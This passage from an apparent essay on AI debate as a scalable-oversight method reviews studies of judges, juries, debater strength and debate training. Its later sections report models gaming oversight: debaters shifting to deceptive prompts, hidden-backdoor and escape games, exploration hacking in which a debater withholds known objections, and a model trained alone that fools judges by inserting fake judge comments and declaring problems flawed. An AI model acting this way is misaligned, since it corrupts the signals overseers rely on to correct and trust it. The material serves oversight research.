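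A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose answers nobody can check. One reply was that a larger team of experts with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. The person who suggested this admitted it "isn't amazing", since it sets the tolerance by what is useful rather than by how often people are wrong.

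The same commenter thought the rule might be far too harsh on Alice. Suppose the oracle can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Bob could falsify every answer that bears on that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. Narrow questions in general have this problem. If ε is 1% of all engineering questions, it could easily cover every question about one bridge.

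### Judges who already have an opinion

Experiments on people's prior beliefs show how far real judges are from the oracle. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. They judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Each participant gave an answer and a confidence rating, followed three rounds of argument, and then answered again. In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides and cited sources. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, which was wrong half the time.

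Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The difference between the final figures was statistically significant (p < 0.01). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect. Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate after debate, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.2).

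When judges started with the right answer and a lone adviser argued against it, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. Adding a second debater offered some protection. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies, which have only one adviser.

Judges' existing opinions remained hard to change. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had given with low confidence, but only 33% of those given with high confidence. Judges in both conditions were overconfident, especially when they reported confidence above 80%. The Brier score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy, so judges' confidence after a consultancy was less accurate than always saying 50%.

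Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar study on less familiar topics. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, each using at most 100 words per round. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, and each person judged only one debate. About half the participants in each experiment began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

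Debate raised the accuracy of single human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Consultancy did not significantly change accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% (p = 1.0). In another experiment, people followed a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0).

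The improvement is evidence for debate, but 57.6% is far below the accuracy that the theorems assume. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. And people may become less useful as judges over time. A reanalysis in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) attributes part of the success of earlier, simpler oversight methods to human judges knowing things that the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

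More confident people were right more often, though their confidence was not well calibrated. Among people who followed a debate, those who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% overall. But a protocol that kept only these high-confidence judgments would discard almost three quarters of all judgments.

### Models as judges

If AI models take over the judging, their errors matter instead. Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to a range of models and collected more than 75,000 judgments. These are results for models to which the researchers had not assigned any beliefs:

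| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved by a statistically significant amount. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, but the drop was just short of significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Gemma, a small open model, went from fairly good to slightly worse than guessing. The larger models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so they had little to learn from a debate but could still be persuaded to abandon a right answer.

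The researchers then instructed models to hold a true or false belief about each topic, as the human participants did. Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 started with. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for copies with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% for copies with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001). Carro and colleagues point out that these judges' instructions conflicted, since the prompt told them both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Rahman and colleagues had a more favourable result with a related method. Their AI judges, which imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without a persona.

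Some model judges also reason badly about good arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) analyzes 12 logic-puzzle debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the wrong verdict. The judge's own logical errors caused 11 of these wrong verdicts, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. In 12 failures on general-knowledge questions, the most common cause was an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer. In some debates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge invented a counterexample, often with faulty arithmetic, and overruled both debaters after they had agreed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improves on consultancy only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

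Human judges' mistakes can be easier to fix. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that human judges often ended debates too early, sometimes straight after changing their minds. Making them wait one more round would give the other side a chance to reply. Debaters can also cause wrong verdicts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), most wrong verdicts in debates happened because the debater arguing for the correct answer performed poorly, often by picking unhelpful quotations.

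### Would a jury do better?

As Carro and colleagues report, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, shows that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. It also warns that a larger jury won't help if its members share the same mistake.

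AI judges often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on deciding whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time. A majority vote of three judges as accurate as the best one would have been right about 97% of the time if their errors had been independent. The jury gained so little because the strongest judges mostly failed on the same questions.

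A jury also needs a sensible way to combine its votes. If four judges score an argument at 0.2 and a fifth, whom a debater has fooled, scores it at 1, the average is 0.36 but the median is still 0.2. *RoPoLL*, a paper on panels of AI judges, proves that one corrupted judge can shift a simple average by any amount if the scores are unbounded. Its robust alternative tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. This protects against a few unreliable jurors, but not against a mistaken belief that most of the jury holds.

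Carro and colleagues got their best results with human judges by regrouping the individual judgments and weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028), while the accuracy of an unweighted vote rose from 43.1% to 62.5% (p = 0.028). Individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so most of the gain came from the debate, and weighted voting added only about four points. UK AISI lists a related question as an open problem, which is whether developers should weight training signals by the human raters' confidence. This weighting can help even when every judge is overconfident, as long as the more confident judges are right more often. It would do harm if a debater learned to make mistaken judges more confident.

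Discussion did not make human judges more accurate. Among participants who talked after the debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When two AI models were added to the discussion, accuracy rose slightly, from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant (p = 1.0).

Discussion mainly made AI judges conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Forcing the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). But in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The experiment can't separate the effects of the models and the personas, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

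Carro and colleagues call their jury results preliminary. No domain expert verified their statements, and the questions required no long chain of reasoning. They also assigned the debaters fixed positions and did no training, so no debater could search for claims that the jury would get wrong. Voudouris and his co-authors consider robustness to that kind of search crucial, and even an excellent jury may lack it. If three jurors are each wrong about a random 5% of questions, independently of one another, the majority is wrong about 0.7%. In an argument with a million leaves, the jury would still misjudge roughly 7,000 of them.

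## Must the honest debater be as able as the dishonest one?

Even a judge who never makes mistakes can rule only on the question the debaters raise. If Bob can't find the faulty line in a pull request, he will point the judge to a correct one. Descriptions of debate therefore usually call for two equally capable AI systems, but the theorems require something slightly different.

In the debate about whether RSA-2048 is prime, Bob is honest and has as much compute as Alice, but he loses because finding a flawed subclaim can take much more computation than creating one, as Li and colleagues point out. In doubly-efficient debate, however, an honest debater with just enough compute to carry out the agreed instructions can beat an opponent with unlimited compute.

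| Protocol | What an honest Alice needs | What an honest Bob needs |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Perfect play | Perfect play |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Compute to carry out the instructions | Compute to carry out the instructions |
| Prover-estimator debate | Correct answers to every subclaim in her tree | Compute to run many copies of Alice |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Correct answers to every subclaim in her tree | The agreed rule and random numbers |

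Prover-estimator debate is the only protocol in which the honest side needs more compute when its opponent has more. Bob's circuit can run a copy of Alice at every gate, so Bob has to be more powerful if Alice is. If both are copies of the same model, Bob has to run for longer to get the extra compute.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, nearly all the difficulty falls on an honest Alice. If she needs time T_D to break up a claim and time T to answer one, her total time in a debate with *d* levels and *q* subclaims per claim is proportional to *d* × (T_D + *q* × T). A cleverer Bob doesn't increase this time. Suppose she needs ten minutes to break a claim into 99 subclaims and one minute to answer each. Three levels then take her about 3 × (10 + 99) = 327 minutes.

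### Compute, knowledge and skill

The theorems measure a debater's strength by its compute. The oracle supplies knowledge, and everyone in the formal model can consult it, so a debater never lacks a fact that a person could supply. A real debater has to predict the person's answer. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal compute, but only Alice's training data included the company's server settings. Bob can't work out by reasoning alone which version of a library the company runs in production, so he may fail to challenge a false claim about it.

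Persuasive skill doesn't appear in the theorems. The oracle gives the same answer about the version number however eloquent the debaters are, but eloquence may sway a human or model judge. Experiments usually vary all three kinds of strength together, because a larger model tends to know more, argue better and use more compute, so a finding about "stronger" debaters rarely shows which of these mattered.

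### Why use two copies of one model?

Developers can make the debaters roughly equal through self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself. Both copies have the same knowledge and, on average, the same skill, and developers can give them the same running time. If training teaches the model a new way to mislead a judge, the honest copy has learned it too and may recognize it. With two separately trained models, one could become more able than the other and earn rewards for false claims that the other can't refute.

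Some arithmetic with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, shows what self-play can achieve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use these scores to rate AI systems in oversight games. A player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − player's score)/400))

Suppose arguing for the right answer is normally worth 100 points. The numbers in this table are invented, but the percentages follow from the formula.

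| Situation | Honest side wins |
|---|---|
| Equal models, right answer easier to argue by 100 points | 64% |
| Same question, dishonest model stronger by 100 points | 50% |
| Same question, dishonest model stronger by 200 points | 36% |
| Equal models, wrong answer easier to argue by 100 points | 36% |

Self-play rules out the two middle rows, but it does nothing about the last one.

### When one side is easier to argue

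Experimenters often have each model argue both sides of a question. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, do this because some answers may be easier to defend than others. Swapping sides makes the comparison between two debaters fair, but it doesn't make the right answer more likely to win. In the last row of the table, each copy wins half its debates after swapping, but the wrong answer still wins 64% of the debates.

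A wrong answer can be easier to argue because its flaw is hard to find, or because the right answer needs a longer argument than the debate allows, as with the bridge and its 20 bolts. Judges' opinions can also favour one side. In the AI panels of Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, lone judges with the right answer gave it up more often than lone judges with the wrong one, even when they had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. The result is also only indirect evidence, because it concerns judges rather than debaters.

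Current models may bias experiments in the other direction. Developers train them to be truthful, so they may argue poorly for statements they take to be false. The 2026 study told its debaters to keep to one coherent line of argument, partly because truthful models might otherwise end up saying the same thing in different words. If the dishonest debater argues poorly because of this training, the honest debater's advantage will look larger than it would against a model trained to win.

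### Arguing against one's own beliefs

Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie seems to assume that the liar knows their answer is false. A debater who sincerely believes a false answer may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the true one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether belief makes a difference.

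The researchers started with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions that have no agreed answer. They put each question five times to four models, GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every question on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. The four models debated each other on these for three rounds in front of a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

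All four models had higher Elo scores when they argued for what they believed. They also differed considerably in overall skill. GPT-o3 won more than 70% of its debates and had an overall Elo score of +110.7, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored +12.9 and the other two had negative scores.

Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder. But the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs, since models learn from much of the same text. When both debaters wrote at the same time, an average of 84.5% of the judge's 24 verdicts on a question favoured the same side, although the models arguing each side kept changing. The researchers suspect that the judge's beliefs played a large part. A debater may therefore have won with a sincere argument because the judge already agreed with it.

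Models were less persuasive when they argued against their own beliefs, even though GPT-5-chat preferred those arguments in a separate comparison. It compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for the model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It usually rated the argument against the belief as clearer and more relevant, and judged that it cited more evidence.

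When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with a model's belief, the model often chose to defend the judge's side instead of its own. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did this more often when they had no opponent, while the two GPT models did it more often in debates. A debater's choice of side is therefore weak evidence of what it believes.

Speaking order also gave an advantage unrelated to truth. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. Having both debaters write at the same time removes this advantage.

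Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment couldn't measure whether the judge became more accurate. If belief does make a debater more persuasive, this helps the judge reach the correct answer only when the belief is true. Two copies of a model that share a misconception would both be more persuasive when arguing for it.

### Making both debaters stronger

The early evidence comes from experiments that strengthened both debaters at once. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models read a story that the judge couldn't see and argued for different answers to a question about it. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive by sampling several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* says this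 is what scalable oversight researchers want to see, because truthfulness improves as developers optimize the debaters' objective.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024, covered a wider range of tasks. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, but by less than in previous studies. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's position at random. It also beat letting the judge answer alone on questions about a text hidden from the judge, but results were mixed when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Hiding the text gives the debaters an advantage in knowledge, since they can quote lines the judge has never read.

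In 2025, Reedi and colleagues used hidden stories again to compare two ways of improving debaters. They wrote 35 prompts, five for each of seven styles of argument, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, they ran debates between the prompts, dropped the worse half, and had a language model write variations on the rest. One version of the experiment scored each prompt on winning debates, whether or not its answer was true. The other scored two prompts together on how well they helped the judge find the right answer.

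Prompts that had competed to win lost less accuracy on new questions. The gap between their training and test accuracy was up to 13.94% smaller, and their test accuracy was at least as good. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model and ten questions, prompts' Elo scores correlated strongly with judge accuracy on the test questions (0.892). This was a very small test, and part of the correlation may come from comparing every style, including one that the researchers kept bad on purpose. In another run, prompts based on rationality did best for most of the competition, but prompts based on deception overtook them in the last two generations.

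The researchers measured judge accuracy with identical copies of a debater on both sides, so the results show what happens when both debaters improve together, but not when only the dishonest one does.

Engels and colleagues also varied the judge. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a Houdini, who tries to escape it. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as Houdinis. The researchers had expected no gain for Houdinis because debate sets them against each other, so a better liar also meets a better opponent. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth, BoolQ, greater ability made little difference to performance in either role.

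By contrast, in a game where one model hid a backdoor in a program and another inspected the code, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Stronger attackers' backdoors were more likely to work, though they weren't harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a model that is 400 general Elo points stronger than a trusted one. The trusted model can oversee the stronger model directly or through a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, and every step has to succeed. With the best number of steps, the success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden backdoors and 9.4% for a war game about an AI system trying to escape. The rates were lower for even stronger systems.

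Debate did best by far, but its success rate of 51.7% is little reassurance, because a judge who tossed a coin between two debaters would be right 50% of the time. The 51.7% figure also describes a gap between the judge and the debaters, so it doesn't show what happens when the dishonest debater is 400 points stronger than the honest one.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines what an honest critic must be able to do for the judge to benefit. A strong model writes a solution, then acts as a critic and agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with software-checkable answers.

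The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that approves every solution has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it never catches an error. The table gives the improvement from consultancy to debate and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

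| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

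In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize what the critic said. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant.

How much better a debater was at checking solutions than at producing them didn't predict whether its critiques made a difference. Every debater could judge solutions more reliably than it could produce them, including the two whose critiques had no effect. For a critique to make a difference, the critic had to know something the judge didn't.

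In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as with the full debate in 94–99% of cases, so later rounds added almost nothing. This suggests that the benefit came mostly from the critic's knowledge and very little from skill in rebuttal.

Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics and reported gains in five of eight pairings. One of the new gains, with gpt-oss on mathematics, arose because the consultant misled the judge, not because debate helped it. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy.

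Judges also relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly) fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect that much of the judging was "rubber stamping". The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which would explain part of the drop.

This critic could agree with the solution instead of attacking it. A commenter said the set-up sounded like "a scaffolded grader", and the researchers accepted that it wasn't adversarial. The study therefore tests whether a knowledgeable critic can help a weaker judge, but leaves open whether an honest critic could beat one that gains from misleading the judge. It also has few pairings, and in each the debater and judge come from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors.

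A weaker judge may do better when AI advisers work together than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. The paper suggests that a weak judge finds it easier to verify an agreement than to choose between two sophisticated arguments. But if both advisers make the same mistake, they can agree on it, and neither has a reason to expose it.

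### Can the judge do without the second debater?

In Li and colleagues' protocol, a short program can play Bob, so the debaters' relative ability hardly matters. Chen and colleagues remove the second debater, but they require either a robust computation or an oracle with a particular mathematical structure.

A robust computation gives the same output even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer may change which questions the computation asks next. The definition allows for this, and doesn't count the later answers as wrong if they correctly answer the new questions. The most efficient protocol for robust computations works like this:

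1. Alice writes down every question to the oracle and its answer, and sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list. She can't feasibly alter the list afterwards without changing the fingerprint.
2. She gives a short cryptographic proof that she knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the computation gives the output she claims when it uses the answers on the list.
3. The judge picks entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the judge puts those questions to the oracle.

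Suppose the computation involves 10,000 questions and tolerates errors in 1% of the answers. If more than 100 of Alice's answers are false, about 300 random checks will expose her 95% of the time. If 100 or fewer are false, the judge may miss them all, but the output is still right. Alice has to commit to her answers before she learns which ones the judge will check, so greater skill doesn't help her unless she can mislead the person about an individual question.

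An Alice with unlimited compute could break the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues' protocol for that case uses checksums and a longer exchange of proofs. When questions depend on the answers to other questions, the number put to the oracle grows with the number of layers of dependence. Five layers require roughly five times as many questions as one.

The alternative condition allows a fragile computation but requires the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree, meaning a formula built from sums and products with only small powers. For example, a database might have four entries, at positions (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with values 1, 0, 0 and 1. The polynomial 1 − x − y + 2xy gives these four values and also has a value at every other position, such as 46 at (4, 7).

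If Alice changes the last entry to 0, the matching polynomial becomes 1 − x − y + xy, which is 18 at (4, 7). The two polynomials differ by xy, so they agree only where x or y is 0. Suppose the judge picks x and y at random from 0 to 100 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. The polynomials then agree at 201 of the 10,201 possible points, so a single question exposes the false entry 98% of the time. Checking one of the four original entries at random would expose it only 25% of the time.

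In the full protocol, Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes all her questions and another that encodes the answers. The judge picks a random point, uses the first polynomial to find the question there, and checks the oracle's answer against the second polynomial at that point. The polynomials must have low degree because two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a small share of the points, provided the range of numbers is large enough.

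That one question may take a lot of work to answer. The value at (4, 7) depends on all four entries, so somebody the judge trusts has to compute it from the whole database.

Li and colleagues point out that these single-prover protocols also need an explicit description of the whole computation at the start, whereas recursive debate lets Alice break up claims as she goes. An honest Alice must carry out that whole computation, so she still has to be capable even with no opponent to match. Some tasks meet neither condition. For example, if people have to judge whether each of 1,000 functions is free of backdoors, one wrong answer can reverse the conclusion, and there is no known polynomial for their judgments. The judge then still needs a Bob who can find the one bad function.

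## Does training reach the play that the theorems assume?

The theorems show that a good strategy exists, or describe what happens once neither debater can do better by changing its strategy. They don't show that training, which can reward only the moves a model tries, will produce debaters that play this way.

Suppose Bob has learned to review code by looking for arithmetic slips, and wins 60% of his debates. He would win 80% if he could trace data from one function to another, but while he is learning to do that, he loses more often than he did before. Training therefore pushes him back to checking arithmetic, and Alice keeps getting rewarded for code whose only bugs are in the flow of data. This is a local equilibrium, because neither debater can gain from a small change of strategy. The theorems concern global equilibria, where neither can gain from any change, however large.

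### What has to go right

Buhl and colleagues set out the conditions under which the theory would apply to a trained model. The table lists the evidence they offer for each condition.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Two models with realistic compute could play an approximate equilibrium | A proof that Bob needs only polynomially more compute than Alice |
| Training has settled down | Further training brings little gain, and the outputs look reasonable |
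| Training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time | Algorithms quickly solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table |
| Training hasn't settled in a poor local equilibrium | No good evidence |
| The models tried the strategies that would have earned high rewards | No reliable method yet |

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the third piece of evidence is weak because nobody could write out a debate as a table. They also say that training might take very long, because a model may know something through rules of thumb, and turning that knowledge into a step-by-step argument could require an enormous tree.

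A steady win rate isn't enough to show that the second condition holds, because the rate would also stay steady if both debaters improved at the same pace. In their experiment with mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues ran a stricter check by matching each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training, and Bob for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither clearly improved, and the researchers saw no clear cycles.

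But Bob may not have reached his best play. In a separate test, the researchers froze Alice and used the correct answers to train Bob to say whether her solutions were right. He learned to do this reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when they instead rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge was too erratic to learn from or too hard to persuade. Bob may therefore have had knowledge that he had little chance to use in the debate.

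The last condition concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, Bob might know a strong objection to a certain kind of code but never raise it. Buhl and colleagues guess that this is the main way training could end up at the wrong equilibrium, but call the guess "mostly a hunch". They set aside cases where a model deliberately manipulates how training changes it, because they assume the system is not extremely superhuman.

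Buhl and colleagues want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice after training and train Bob further against her. If she won 60% of debates before and still wins 58%, Bob probably had few good objections left to find. If she falls to 35%, the original training had missed some. But if Bob is deliberately holding back, he might also do so in this test. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a solution will require new methods of looking inside the models.

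An exploration guarantee is useful only if the judge's verdicts are mostly right. Otherwise, a model that explores thoroughly will also find the judge's mistakes. Even a model that has reached the right equilibrium may play badly on new kinds of questions, so the safety case requires debate training to continue after deployment.

### A game with 10⁴⁷⁰ moves

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different statements of 100 tokens. The usual algorithms for learning to play a game keep a score for every move, which is impossible with this many possible moves.

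Game theorists measure learning by regret, the average difference between what a player earned and what the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Players can reduce their regret this way in very large games if they have a procedure that returns a good reply to any opponent. If the procedure spreads its choices over several good replies, the regret and the computation can depend on the logarithm of the number of moves.

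The natural logarithm of 10⁴⁷⁰ is only about 1,080. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the player learns after each round what every move would have earned, a standard bound therefore limits average regret to 0.01 after about 5.4 million rounds. Reducing that limit to 0.001, about the error allowed in the earlier worked example of Theorem 6.2, takes 100 times as many rounds.

These results assume that the player can find a good reply, but training a language model may fail to produce one. They also describe play averaged over the whole of training. Developers normally deploy a late version of the model, which may play very differently from that average if the players are still cycling through strategies.

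### Why the order of updates matters

The earlier table of code submissions shows how such a cycle can start. Under lenient scoring, Alice earned 1 point for correct code and 2 for a bug that Bob missed, and she lost 1 for a bug that he found. If Bob tests the parser, Alice's best reply is a bug in the networking part. Bob then switches to testing networking, so Alice moves her bug to the parser, and Bob switches back. If each always plays the best reply to the other's last move, Alice never submits correct code, although honesty is her best strategy as the leader.

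Smaller steps can break the cycle. Suppose Alice starts with correct code 20% of the time and each bug 40% of the time. Each update makes a choice about 10% more frequent, relative to the others, for every point it would have earned. Bob either always tests the parser or, before each of Alice's updates, switches to whichever bug is more common. After 50 updates, the share of correct code is as follows:

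| Scoring | Bob always tests the parser | Bob adapts before each update |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.3% | 75% |
| Strict | 98.7% | 99.8% |

Under lenient scoring, Alice learns honesty only if Bob's learning keeps up with hers. When it does, each bug earns her an average of half a point, so she gradually shifts to writing correct code. Under strict scoring, where honesty is a dominant strategy, Alice learns it even if Bob never changes.

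A dominant strategy should be easier to reach than a Stackelberg equilibrium, because training can reward it from the first update, while the follower in a Stackelberg game must first learn to respond well. None of the training experiments below uses Li and colleagues' protocol, so they don't test whether it has this advantage in practice.

In prover-estimator debate, where Alice (the prover) is the leader, the example supports updating Bob (the estimator) several times for each update to Alice, but it also shows that this isn't enough if Alice takes large steps. For future work, Guan and Hou recommend many estimator updates per prover update, a lower learning rate for the prover, and a stricter penalty on how far the prover moves from the original model.

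### Training a prover and an estimator

In their experiment, Guan and Hou already updated the estimator five times as often as the prover. They trained the two roles as separate copies of the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Each debate began with the claim that a given answer was correct, and larger commercial models served as the oracle.

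Training ran for up to 100 rounds, so the prover received about 20 updates. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a clear upward trend, and its Brier score remained erratic. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. A measure of the prover's distance from the original model was almost flat, so training had hardly changed it. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to train.

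In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%. The measurements suggest that the prover learned almost nothing. This is a simpler failure than the one described in the abstract, which says that the agents learned degenerate strategies, including ones that exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that training can find the equilibrium. Their experiment supports this for small models with short, shallow debates, but it provides little evidence about what a competent prover would learn. It also departed from the theory, which gives the estimator the opposite of the prover's reward, by training the estimator directly on the oracle's answers to subclaims. The most useful practical lesson is that a prover has to be able to write coherent subclaims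 before it can learn anything from a reward for choosing among them.

### From assigned answers to chosen ones

Earlier debate-training experiments also used QuALITY. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes two-player debates about questions with two possible answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was, by its own account, the first work to show that training models to win debates could make a judge more accurate. The judge couldn't see the story, apart from the passages the debaters quoted. The researchers trained the debaters with a variant of direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred output in each pair more likely.

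Both projects assigned each debater an answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. So they could measure whether training helped the judge, but not whether it led a debater to choose the correct answer. The more recent experiments on mathematics let Alice choose her answer and measure how often it is right.

### What happens without an opponent?

A model trained against a judge, with no second debater, often learns to convince the judge without getting more answers right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on verdicts from the same model. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

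A panel of judges would not have prevented this. After one round of training, judges from three model families all accepted the model's answers to 255 questions on which they had not all accepted its earlier answers. For 117 of those questions, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer. The effect was weaker for a Llama model whose judge was stricter at the start, accepting 13% of wrong answers instead of 65%.

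The model can fool its judge without an elaborate trick. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found that language models judging mathematics were easy to exploit, and the answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions.

Kenton and colleagues saw cruder methods when they trained Alice alone. She inserted comments written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also declared problems flawed and relied on authoritative language. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

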